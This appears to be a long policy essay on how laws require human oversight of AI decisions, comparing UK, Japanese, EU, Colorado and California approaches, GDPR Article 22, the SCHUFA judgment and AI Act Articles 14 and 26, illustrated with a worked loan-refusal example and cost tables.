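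### What the threshold leaves out

The calculation holds only if the rule stays useful for as long as cases keep coming, which is doubtful in AI. With 3,000 cases a year, the rule saves $6 million a year, so a regulator that had to rewrite it from scratch every year at a cost of $10 million would lose money. Rules about people and procedures should last longer than rules about technology. A five-day deadline for reviewing a refusal will make sense for as long as lenders refuse people, but a rule about how a model must display its reasons may not suit the next kind of model.

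Companies can also game a detailed rule, because they know exactly what it covers. A lender that must review refusals can avoid a review by offering unwanted applicants a tiny loan at a terrible interest rate instead of refusing them. A judge applying a general principle can treat such an offer as a refusal. But companies can game principles too. A company knows its own costs better than the regulator does, so when the argument is about how much oversight is reasonable, it can exaggerate what more oversight would cost. Under a fixed rule, exaggerating doesn't help the company unless it can get the rule changed.

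Critics usually blame general principles for unequal treatment, since two inspectors can reach opposite conclusions about the same practice. Detailed rules can also be unfair, because they apply the same requirements to very different organizations. A credit union that refuses loans to 40 people a month, most of whom the manager has met, must do the same paperwork for each refusal as a lender that refuses 4,000 strangers.

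Vague duties probably hurt small firms most, because legal advice, like an audit, is a fixed cost. If it costs $60,000 a year to find out what a duty of "effective oversight" requires, a lender with 120,000 applications pays 50 cents per application and a credit union with 2,000 pays $30. The credit union may give up a lawful product because it can't be sure the product is lawful. A large lender with its own legal department may interpret the same duty in its own favor and bet that the regulator won't challenge it. A vague duty can thus deter cautious firms from harmless activities while barely restraining confident ones. Regulators can reduce this effect by publishing worked examples or answering questions in advance, though they then bear much of the cost of writing a detailed rule.

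### Britain's five principles

The UK tried to govern AI mainly through general principles. The five principles in a government white paper of March 2023 were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a decision. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, describes them as non-binding. Human control is not one of the five, though accountability and contestability are hard to achieve without it. Existing regulators were to apply the principles in their own fields. The government claimed support from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation that followed.

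The white paper included a plan to require regulators, once parliamentary time allowed, to have "due regard" to the principles, according to the law firm Wiggin. Parliament never passed that duty. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 announced narrower, binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) recorded that in January 2025 the government agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation and promised a consultation shortly. Over a year later there was neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026).

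Meanwhile the regulators' job changed, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. The white paper expected them to use their enforcement powers on AI, while a later Labour plan encouraged them to promote AI in their sectors. A regulator can do both, but if regulators bring few cases, companies don't learn what a principle such as "fairness" requires.

How well the British approach works depends on the company, because its principles rely on existing regulators and add little where those regulators have no power. A British lender already answers to a financial regulator, a data protection regulator and the equality laws, whether or not it uses AI. The data protection regulator told a parliamentary inquiry that the challenges of AI were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation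 Of AI* (2026). A company that sells access to a frontier model faces much less regulation. The same summary notes that current law applies mainly when someone puts AI to use, and that regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent its release.

The inquiry's report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. Computer Weekly (2026) reported from one of the committee's hearings that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, and that they need more money and closer cooperation. In November a House of Commons committee also called for a bill and a separate regulator. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a duty to report incidents, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select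 Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The government has not agreed. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that international agreement should come before a domestic AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is no timetable for such a law and that existing regulators keep their role. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, based on the idea that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This principle is very general, and Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The compact would need the agreement of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

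Ministers may get new powers sooner by another route. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the government's October proposal to add a clause to its cyber security bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. As with a principle in a statute, companies would learn what the power means only when someone uses it, but a minister would decide the meaning instead of a regulator or a court.

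### Japan's reliance on cooperation

Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025. The law set up a headquarters under the prime minister to draw up a national AI plan. It asks companies to try to cooperate with the government's measures but doesn't fine those that don't. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. Existing law still covers fraud, privacy and discrimination, and voluntary guidelines for business add some detail.

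Kaplow's calculation has little bearing on such a law, because almost nobody will pay a lawyer to interpret a duty that carries no penalty. The law's effect depends on whether companies care about official disapproval. A Japanese bank that deals with its regulator every month probably does. A foreign company that sells model access over the internet has less reason to, and if it ignored the advice, the government would have to find another law to use against it or pass a new one. The approach is cheap and easy to revise, which suits a government that wants more companies to use AI, but it offers little protection against a company that decides not to cooperate.

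### How the EU turns a general duty into detail

The EU tries to combine the benefits of principles and detailed rules by writing the principle into law and having experts write the details afterwards. It has used this method since the 1980s to regulate the safety of products such as toys and machinery. The method has five steps.

1. The legislature writes an essential requirement into the law, which is a general result that a product must achieve. One of the AI Act's essential requirements is that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use.
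2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. These are private associations of national standards organisations.
3. A committee of experts, many of them from companies in the field, drafts a technical standard. The national organisations comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is now a harmonised standard.
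5. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that its product meets the requirements that the standard covers, unless they can show that it doesn't.

A harmonised standard might require the lender's scoring software to show the main factors behind each score on screen and to log every time an officer overrides one. If the supplier builds and documents these features, an inspector who thinks the oversight is poor has to prove it. The standard is voluntary, but a supplier that doesn't follow it has to show by its own evidence that people can oversee the product effectively. A small supplier will nearly always follow the standard, while a large one with an unusual design can rely on its own evidence, an option that a rule in the statute would not have given it.

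The main objection to the method is that it leaves part of a value judgement to a committee where companies can afford to send experts and consumer groups often can't. Deciding what counts as "effective" oversight partly means deciding how many wrongful refusals people should accept for the sake of cheaper loans. The standards have also been hard to get without paying for them, though in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest in access to harmonised standards outweighed the standards bodies' copyright.

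### Why the high-risk duties are late

The method depends on the standards being ready before the duties begin, and for the AI Act they were not. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. The duties for most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and released only a draft, on 19 May, according to Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Suppliers unsure whether their products were high-risk then had eleven weeks to find out and comply, using a text that the Commission could still change. More than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because the guidance and standards were missing.

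They got most of what they wanted. The Commission included a delay in the Digital Omnibus, its November 2025 package to simplify digital rules. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. National Law Review (2026) warns companies against reading this as a broad pause. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, notes that the Omnibus also added new prohibitions.

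The Commission first wanted the duties to start when the standards arrived, with a final date in case they never did, but the legislators dropped this link. The law firm Paul Weiss's *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Fixed dates are probably the better choice. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and a deadline that waits for the standards gives those companies a reason to work slowly. With a fixed date, these companies bear the consequences of late standards, but so do small suppliers that have no seat on the committee, for whom a second delay would be tempting.

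Defenders of the postponement say that enforcing the duties on time would have been unfair. Breaking them can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a company can't be expected to risk that much on its own reading of "effective". Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told the European Parliament that the Omnibus would give "a bit more time to work on either guidelines or specification or standards", and so provide legal certainty. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason, though Danish Standards is Denmark's national standards body and has an interest in standards being seen as important.

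Some in industry see the delay as evidence that the EU legislated before anyone knew how to comply. Civil rights groups that opposed the Omnibus think companies knew enough to comply and won the delay by lobbying. Both are partly right. European standards often take about three years to write, and the Commission allowed less than two for a subject with no established practice, while the Act itself was still under negotiation. The delay seems to reflect a bad timetable more than a bad method.

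But the missing standards can't justify delaying the duties that could have begun without them. The standards mattered most to the supplier, which has to design its product around them. The lender's main duty under the Act is to put competent, trained people in charge of oversight, and it could have started on that without any technical standard. The Act's requirement that two people verify a biometric match was already precise, but the EU postponed it along with the vague duties.

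The delay also harms applicants. In the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027, the lender refuses 64,000 people, 1,600 of them by mistake on the earlier assumption of 1,200 wrongful refusals a year. If the Act's duties would have led the lender to catch a fifth of these mistakes, the delay leaves 320 people wrongly refused, at a total loss of $640,000, though EU data protection law still protects some of them. A supplier might easily have spent more than that redesigning a product twice, once on a guess and again when the standard came out, so the delay may have been worth it for this one duty. It is harder to justify if the supplier serves fifty lenders, because the losses to applicants multiply while the redesign costs stay the same.

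A later start does not guarantee that the details will be ready. The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines that the Commission still had to issue after the Omnibus passed, including some on how companies should manage risk.

### The lender's duty, written both ways

A legislature that wants a lender to supervise its scoring system could write a general principle, such as "The lender shall ensure effective oversight," or a detailed rule, such as "A trained officer shall review every refusal within five days."

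The rule is less demanding than it looks because it sets no minimum review time. At ten minutes a file, the lender's 4,000 monthly refusals would keep five officers busy full-time. But one officer spending thirty seconds on each file could finish in 33 hours, and the lender would still comply because that officer has attended a two-hour course.

A more conscientious lender hires the five officers. Then a holiday campaign doubles the number of refusals, but the five-day deadline still applies, so the officers halve the time they spend on each file. Even without the campaign, if one refusal in ten happens because the applicant is under 18 or left the income box blank, the officers spend 67 hours a month reviewing decisions that nobody would dispute.

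The word "refusal" is the rule's biggest problem. If the lender turns a quarter of its refusals into offers that no sensible person would accept, 1,000 people a month lose their review, and the inspector still sees a perfect record. The rule also does nothing for people whom the system wrongly approves for loans they can't repay, though such a loan may hurt them more than a refusal.

The principle covers all of these people, at least in theory, because a bad offer and a reckless approval are both failures of oversight. It also lets the lender use its officers sensibly, for example by having them spend half an hour on each applicant just below the minimum score and no time on applicants under 18.

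The problems with a general principle take longer to appear than those with a detailed rule. Suppose the law requires "effective" human control, and a lender decides that checking a random 80 of its refusals each month, or 2%, is enough. A competitor checks all of its refusals to meet the same standard. An applicant who suspects a mistake can't point to any required step that the lender skipped. After three years the regulator inspects the lender and objects. The lender hires an expert to defend the sample, and a year later a court rules that the sample should have concentrated on borderline scores. By then the lender has refused 192,000 people under its own reading of the law, and it may also be fined for breaching a standard that the court had only just clarified. Small lenders who followed the case might reasonably conclude that they should stop using scoring software.

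The legislature can use both sentences, but it has to say how they fit together. If it copies the EU's method, a lender that reviews every refusal within five days is presumed to provide effective oversight. The credit union then knows what to do, but the lender whose officer spends thirty seconds on each review also benefits, because the regulator must prove that the reviews are ineffective. If the five-day review is instead a minimum, every lender must do it and the general duty still applies. The regulator can then pursue the thirty-second reviews and the fake offers directly, but the credit union is again unsure what else it has to do. The presumption makes more sense if the regulator's main worry is deterring small firms, and the minimum if it is evasion by large ones. A statute could set the minimum for lenders above a certain size and give the presumption to the rest.

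## Requiring a person to make or review a decision

Many human control requirements apply to single decisions, such as a refused loan, a rejected insurance claim or a dismissal. Drafters must choose which decisions the requirement covers, whether a person acts before the decision takes effect or only afterwards, what counts as a review, and whether the affected individual must request it. Depending on these choices, a refused applicant may get a careful review, a cursory one or none.

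### Which decisions the duty covers

Article 22 of the GDPR is the model for many later laws. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

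A lender can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on its decisions, because they are then arguably no longer "solely" automated. Checking each of the lender's 48,000 annual refusals for thirty seconds would cost $20,000 a year, while ten-minute reviews would cost $400,000. On a literal reading, either would free the lender from Article 22.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect most uses of AI to fall outside the word "solely", and worry that the public will learn little about them. They point out that the EU's draft AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop and say no more.

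European regulators responded by reading "solely" more broadly. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that, on this reading, a decision is solely automated if no one takes a meaningful and active part in it. The officer's thirty-second review then doesn't count. But to act against the lender, a regulator has to show that the review wasn't meaningful, and the lender can present 48,000 signed files as evidence that it was.

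### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

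In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies under three conditions, namely that there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. The credit agency SCHUFA made this calculation automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. When a bank "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is therefore itself a decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

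Under this reasoning, a token reviewer is useless to the bank and the agency, because the legally relevant decision has already taken place in SCHUFA's computers by the time an officer signs the refusal.

The judges were mainly concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would get no explanation of the agency's score. The agency would have no duty to explain it, and the bank generally doesn't have the information to do so. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no applicant invokes it.

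The least clear point was whether a score could be a "decision" at all, and the court settled it by relying on the German court's description of how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) noted. The court gave no figure for how often a bank must refuse people with low scores to count as drawing strongly on the score. A bank that refuses 98% of them clearly does, but one that refuses 70% may or may not.

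The judgment also concerned three parties, while the lender in the running example runs the scoring software itself. The lender holds the applicant's data and can demand documentation from its supplier, so there is less reason to worry that nobody can explain the score. But the score plays a "determining role", in the court's words, in the lender's refusals, so a cautious lender would assume that Article 22 applies.

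The agency is in a harder position than the lender because it usually has no contract with the applicant, so it can hardly claim that scoring them is necessary for one. It needs either consent or a national law that authorises scoring. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law was good enough, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### Measuring the machine's influence

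Colorado's test is how much the machine's output affected the decision, not whether the decision was "solely" automated. Its 2024 act, which never took effect, covered any output that helped make an important decision and was "capable of altering" the outcome, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced it, is somewhat narrower. It applies if the output is more than a trivial factor and actually affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay that date.

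Colorado's new law covers lending, along with jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It drops the 2024 act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, which will probably bring many more businesses into scope, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A lender can't avoid the law by having someone briefly look over refusals, because the automated score still affects the outcome.

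California's privacy regulator, by contrast, excludes systems from its rules on automated decisions if their outputs receive meaningful human review. This gives lenders a reason to review outputs carefully, since they then avoid the other duties, but it also gives careless lenders a reason to exaggerate what their officers do. Colorado treats careful and careless lenders alike, so neither gains much legally by reviewing refusals before sending them. ZwillGen thinks a Colorado company might still argue that an output has no material influence if a person checks every output against the inputs and reaches an independent judgment. If courts accept that argument, the two states' rules will differ less than they appear to.

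Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome also deals with lenders that offer terms nobody would accept instead of refusing applicants. It includes prices or terms so much worse than those offered to similar people that they effectively deny the service. A lender could reply that it makes the same bad offer to everyone with a similar score, and the main dispute would probably be whether those people are the right comparison.

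### Before the decision or after it

Since January 2025, California's health insurance law SB 1120 has prohibited AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is necessary. Georgia's statute requires a professional only for refusals, whereas California's also applies when, for example, an insurer approves ten days in hospital after the doctor asked for twenty.

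Colorado law lets a lender use an AI system to refuse applicants and requires human involvement only afterwards. Within thirty days of a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant what it decided, what part the system played and how to ask for a review.

The GDPR combines the two. It generally prohibits fully automating significant decisions, so a person must be involved beforehand, but a lender that can rely on the contract exception may automate the decision and offer human review afterwards. The exception applies only if automation is "necessary" for the contract, and lenders and regulators disagree about what that means. A lender with 10,000 applications a month can say that it couldn't offer quick loans at its prices without automation, while a regulator can answer that other lenders manage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would favour the lenders,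 under which a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The United Kingdom has gone further in allowing automated decisions. It inherited Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU and replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A company may now make significant decisions about people solely by automated means, without first finding an exception. It must tell them about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, where the company still needs explicit consent or a strong public-interest ground.

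Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the British change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that it doesn't apply to earlier decisions. The change probably matters less to the lender than this description suggests, because a lender that could use the contract exception already owed its applicants nearly the same safeguards. It matters more to companies that had no exception to rely on, such as a credit agency in SCHUFA's position. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but need not follow it. If they did, the agency's scores would now be lawful as long as it provided the safeguards.

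Review before a decision takes effect protects people who would never complain, and it prevents harm instead of repairing it. Review afterwards is cheaper, and the reviewer can see evidence that the applicant sends in, such as a payslip that the system misread. Legislators have good reason to require review beforehand in medical care, because a patient may die before an appeal is decided. A refused borrower can often get the loan a few weeks later, though not always in time to buy the car they needed for a new job. Verfassungsblog also doubts that complaints to online platforms always bring a remedy in time.

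### What makes a review real

Older laws mostly don't define the quality of review they require, but Colorado's new law does so in some detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision and be trained for the task. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations and the main factors behind it. They must not "default to the system output".

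An inspector can check most of these conditions from documents, such as a job description, a training record or a screenshot of what the officer sees. Defaulting is harder to check because it concerns how the officer thinks. An officer who agrees with the system 97% of the time may be deferring to it, or the system may be right 97% of the time. Finding out how often reviewers catch errors takes empirical evidence, which a definition can't provide.

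Colorado's Attorney General must fill in the details by 1 January 2027. The August 2026 draft rules would stress the independence of the review and the reviewer's authority to override the system, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that they also cover who may carry out the review and what records a company must keep.

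California's medical law lists what the professional must consider: the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Lawmakers could easily write a similar list for loans, covering the application, proof of income and repayment history. Such a list doesn't guarantee careful thought, but reading the documents takes time, so the list in effect sets a rough minimum length for the review.

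The British Act uses two very different tests. For companies and the police, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, which makes it harder to treat signing off on a score as meaningful involvement. Ministers may also declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside that definition if an official could have stepped in, even if the official never looked at it.

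### Whether the person has to ask

California's medical rule applies to every patient, whether or not they complain. Colorado's law provides human review only on request, as do the British safeguards and the GDPR's exceptions for human intervention.

The difference is large even if every review is equally good. For example, the lender could have the same figures for wrongful refusals and ten-minute reviews as before, while 5% of all refused applicants, and 10% of those wrongly refused, ask for a review.

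| | Review of every refusal | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | 48,000 | 2,400 |
| Cost to the lender | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who get a review | 1,200 | 120 |
| Mistakes corrected | 240 | 24 |
| Losses avoided | $480,000 | $48,000 |

Review on request brings $2.40 of benefit for each dollar spent, compared with $1.20 for universal review, because the people who ask are more likely to have a good case. But it leaves nine-tenths of the correctable mistakes in place. Thirty-second checks of every file cost the lender the same $20,000 as review on request and do much less good. The applicant's own evidence may also help the reviewer catch a larger share of mistakes, which would increase the benefit of review on request.

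Some people are less likely to ask than others, because they may not know that software was involved, may not read English well or may assume that the refusal was correct. The contents of the refusal letter therefore matter a great deal. The draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the lender to give specific reasons and, where a score contributed to the refusal, to disclose it. A reference to the lender's "internal standards" would not be enough. An applicant who learns that her length of employment counted against her can check whether the lender has the right figure.

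Under the new Colorado right, the lender must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute sets no deadline for finishing it. The lender might argue that reviewing a $300 loan costs more than its profit on the loan. Only the Attorney General can enforce the right, and the legislature funded the equivalent of two-fifths of a full-time employee to implement the law in its first budget year, so it may be some time before anyone tests that argument.

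### Why Colorado rewrote its law and California vetoed a bill

Colorado's 2024 act imposed a duty of reasonable care on those who built or used high-risk AI and required impact assessments. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and businesses that objected to the cost. Many people in the technology industry said that companies would avoid Colorado. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that federal opposition and a lawsuit put pressure on the state. The Senate passed a replacement act by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect.

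The rewrite dropped the impact assessments but kept the right to human review and defined it more carefully. The 2024 act required an appeal with human review "if technically feasible", a condition that any lender with trained staff could meet. The rewrite's condition, "commercially reasonable", gives companies more room to refuse. Legislators probably kept human review because it costs a company little when few people ask for it, and because voters understand it more easily than an impact assessment.

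California's SB 7, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied "primarily" on such a system, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information. This second requirement would have applied to managers who simply approve whatever the software recommends.

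Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about misuse but objected that the bill's notice duties were unfocused and covered even innocuous tools, and that its limits on employers were too broad. He also wanted to see first how well California's new regulations on automated decisions worked. His reasons were mostly about the bill's scope and had little to do with requiring a person to decide on dismissals. A law against dismissals decided by AI alone passed in September 2026. The word "alone" has the same weakness as "solely", so such a rule needs something like SB 7's second step to cover a manager who merely confirms the result.

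### Human judgment over the use of force

US military policy uses equally open wording. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Because the directive is a department policy, a Secretary of Defense can rewrite it without Congress's approval. On nuclear weapons, Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use them requires positive human action. This statement of policy prohibits nothing specific. A 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied funding for any launch without "meaningful human control", but it expired with that Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI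 Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would forbid the department to use AI to launch a nuclear weapon and would restrict autonomous killing without human authorisation. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### One loan refusal under each wording

Suppose the lender's software has an applicant's old salary on file, and her score is eight points below the minimum. In the first version, the system refuses her without human review. In the second, an officer confirms the refusal after looking at the screen for thirty seconds. In the third, the system automatically offers her a very small loan at a very high interest rate. The table treats each wording as if it applied to this lender.

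| Wording | Nobody looks | Officer confirms in thirty seconds | Unusable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" read literally | Covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| GDPR, as regulators and the SCHUFA judgment read it | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |
| UK 2025 Act, "no meaningful human involvement" | Allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with safeguards if the check isn't meaningful | Arguable |
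| Colorado's new law, "materially influence" | Allowed, with review on request | Allowed, with review on request | Covered if the terms effectively deny the loan |
| "Not by AI alone", as for dismissals | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the law defines the person's role | Depends on what counts as a refusal |
| California's medical rule, rewritten for loans | Forbidden | Forbidden if the officer didn't consider the file | Forbidden, because it modifies the request |

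Only the rewritten medical rule would have an officer see her payslip without her doing anything. Under Colorado's law, she has to read the notice, suspect a mistake and ask, but she can then have the salary corrected and the decision reviewed. A literal reading of "solely" does not protect her in the second version, even though a thirty-second glance at a score is very unlikely to reveal an outdated salary.

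The ranking changes if the machine instead approves a loan that she can't repay. A loan contract has legal effects, so the wording of the GDPR and the British Act covers an automatic approval. Colorado gives a right to a review only after an adverse outcome, and a rule modelled on the medical one would let the machine approve any loan.

A legislature could also combine these wordings by requiring an officer to consider the file whenever a score falls just below the minimum, and providing review on request for everyone else. If a quarter of the lender's refusals are that close and they contain 60% of its mistakes, the compulsory reviews would cost $100,000 a year, correct 144 mistakes and save applicants $288,000. Compulsory review of these cases would give a better return than reviewing every refusal, and would reach far more people than review only on request. The applicant in the example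 would get her review without asking, but someone sixty points below the minimum because of a similar error would still have to request one.

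## Requiring systems that people can oversee

A loan officer with ten minutes, good training and full authority can still miss an outdated salary if the software shows her only a score. Her chance of catching the mistake depends partly on choices the software's supplier made before the lender bought it. The EU's AI Act therefore begins with requirements for the product in Article 14, which binds the provider (here, the supplier), and adds duties for the deployer (the lender) in Article 26. Outside biometric identification, neither article requires anyone to review individual decisions. Both will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, after the postponement.

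### What the supplier has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the article's five paragraphs as they stand after the July 2026 amendments. Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from the system's intended use and from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight supplements those requirements and does not replace them, so a provider can't excuse a discriminatory score by pointing out that an officer could have overridden it. A provider that builds alerts only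 for loans likely to default also fails to serve the paragraph's aim, because those alerts protect the lender's profits.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build measures into the product where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could design a screen that shows the date of each piece of data, or instruct the deployer that no officer should review more than forty files a day. Writing an instruction is much cheaper than building a feature, and paragraph 3 on its own seems to let the provider choose. Paragraph 1 limits that choice, because an instruction can't make oversight effective if the screen doesn't show what the officer needs to see.

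Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

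### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and a trained checker catches 80% of them. One checker lets 20 through, while two working independently let through only 4. If the second checker copies the first one's answer half the time, 12 get through. A deployer that shows the second checker the first one's answer may therefore lose half the benefit of the second check. Requiring both checkers to agree also loses more true matches, almost 10% if each checker wrongly rejects 5%.

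EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-check rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the protection where people need it most.

The police still face other limits, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. When they use biometric identification after the event to search for a suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a court or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the data. They need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts. They also may not base a decision that legally harms someone "solely" on the match. As in data protection law, that word leaves room for a token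 human sign-off.

### What the deployer has to do

The 2022 paper *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* criticised the draft Act for putting little emphasis on the responsibilities of the people who oversee AI systems. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this criticism. It requires deployers to choose competent, trained people with enough authority, give them the necessary support, and follow the provider's instructions. The necessary support presumably includes enough time, though this isn't explicit in the Act.

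Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. If the provider's instructions set a limit of forty files a day, a regulator could treat the limit as binding, while the lender could reply that it may set its own caseloads. The Act doesn't clearly settle this question, which matters because caseload probably affects the quality of review more than anything else the lender controls.

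The deployer must also check that any data it feeds in is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

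A bank that complies with EU rules on financial firms' internal governance is treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty. Legislators wrote those rules largely to keep banks financially sound, but a sound bank can still wrongly turn people down. The exception doesn't cover the duty to assign competent staff.

### Which systems the duty covers

Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a lender can't get off the list by having an officer make the final decision, although on a literal reading that is enough to escape the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a person's involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk. High-risk systems must have oversight, and having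 it doesn't exempt them, so careful and careless lenders have the same duties, as in Colorado.

The drafts also treat linked AI systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A supplier therefore can't avoid the requirements by selling one module that estimates income and another that ranks applicants.

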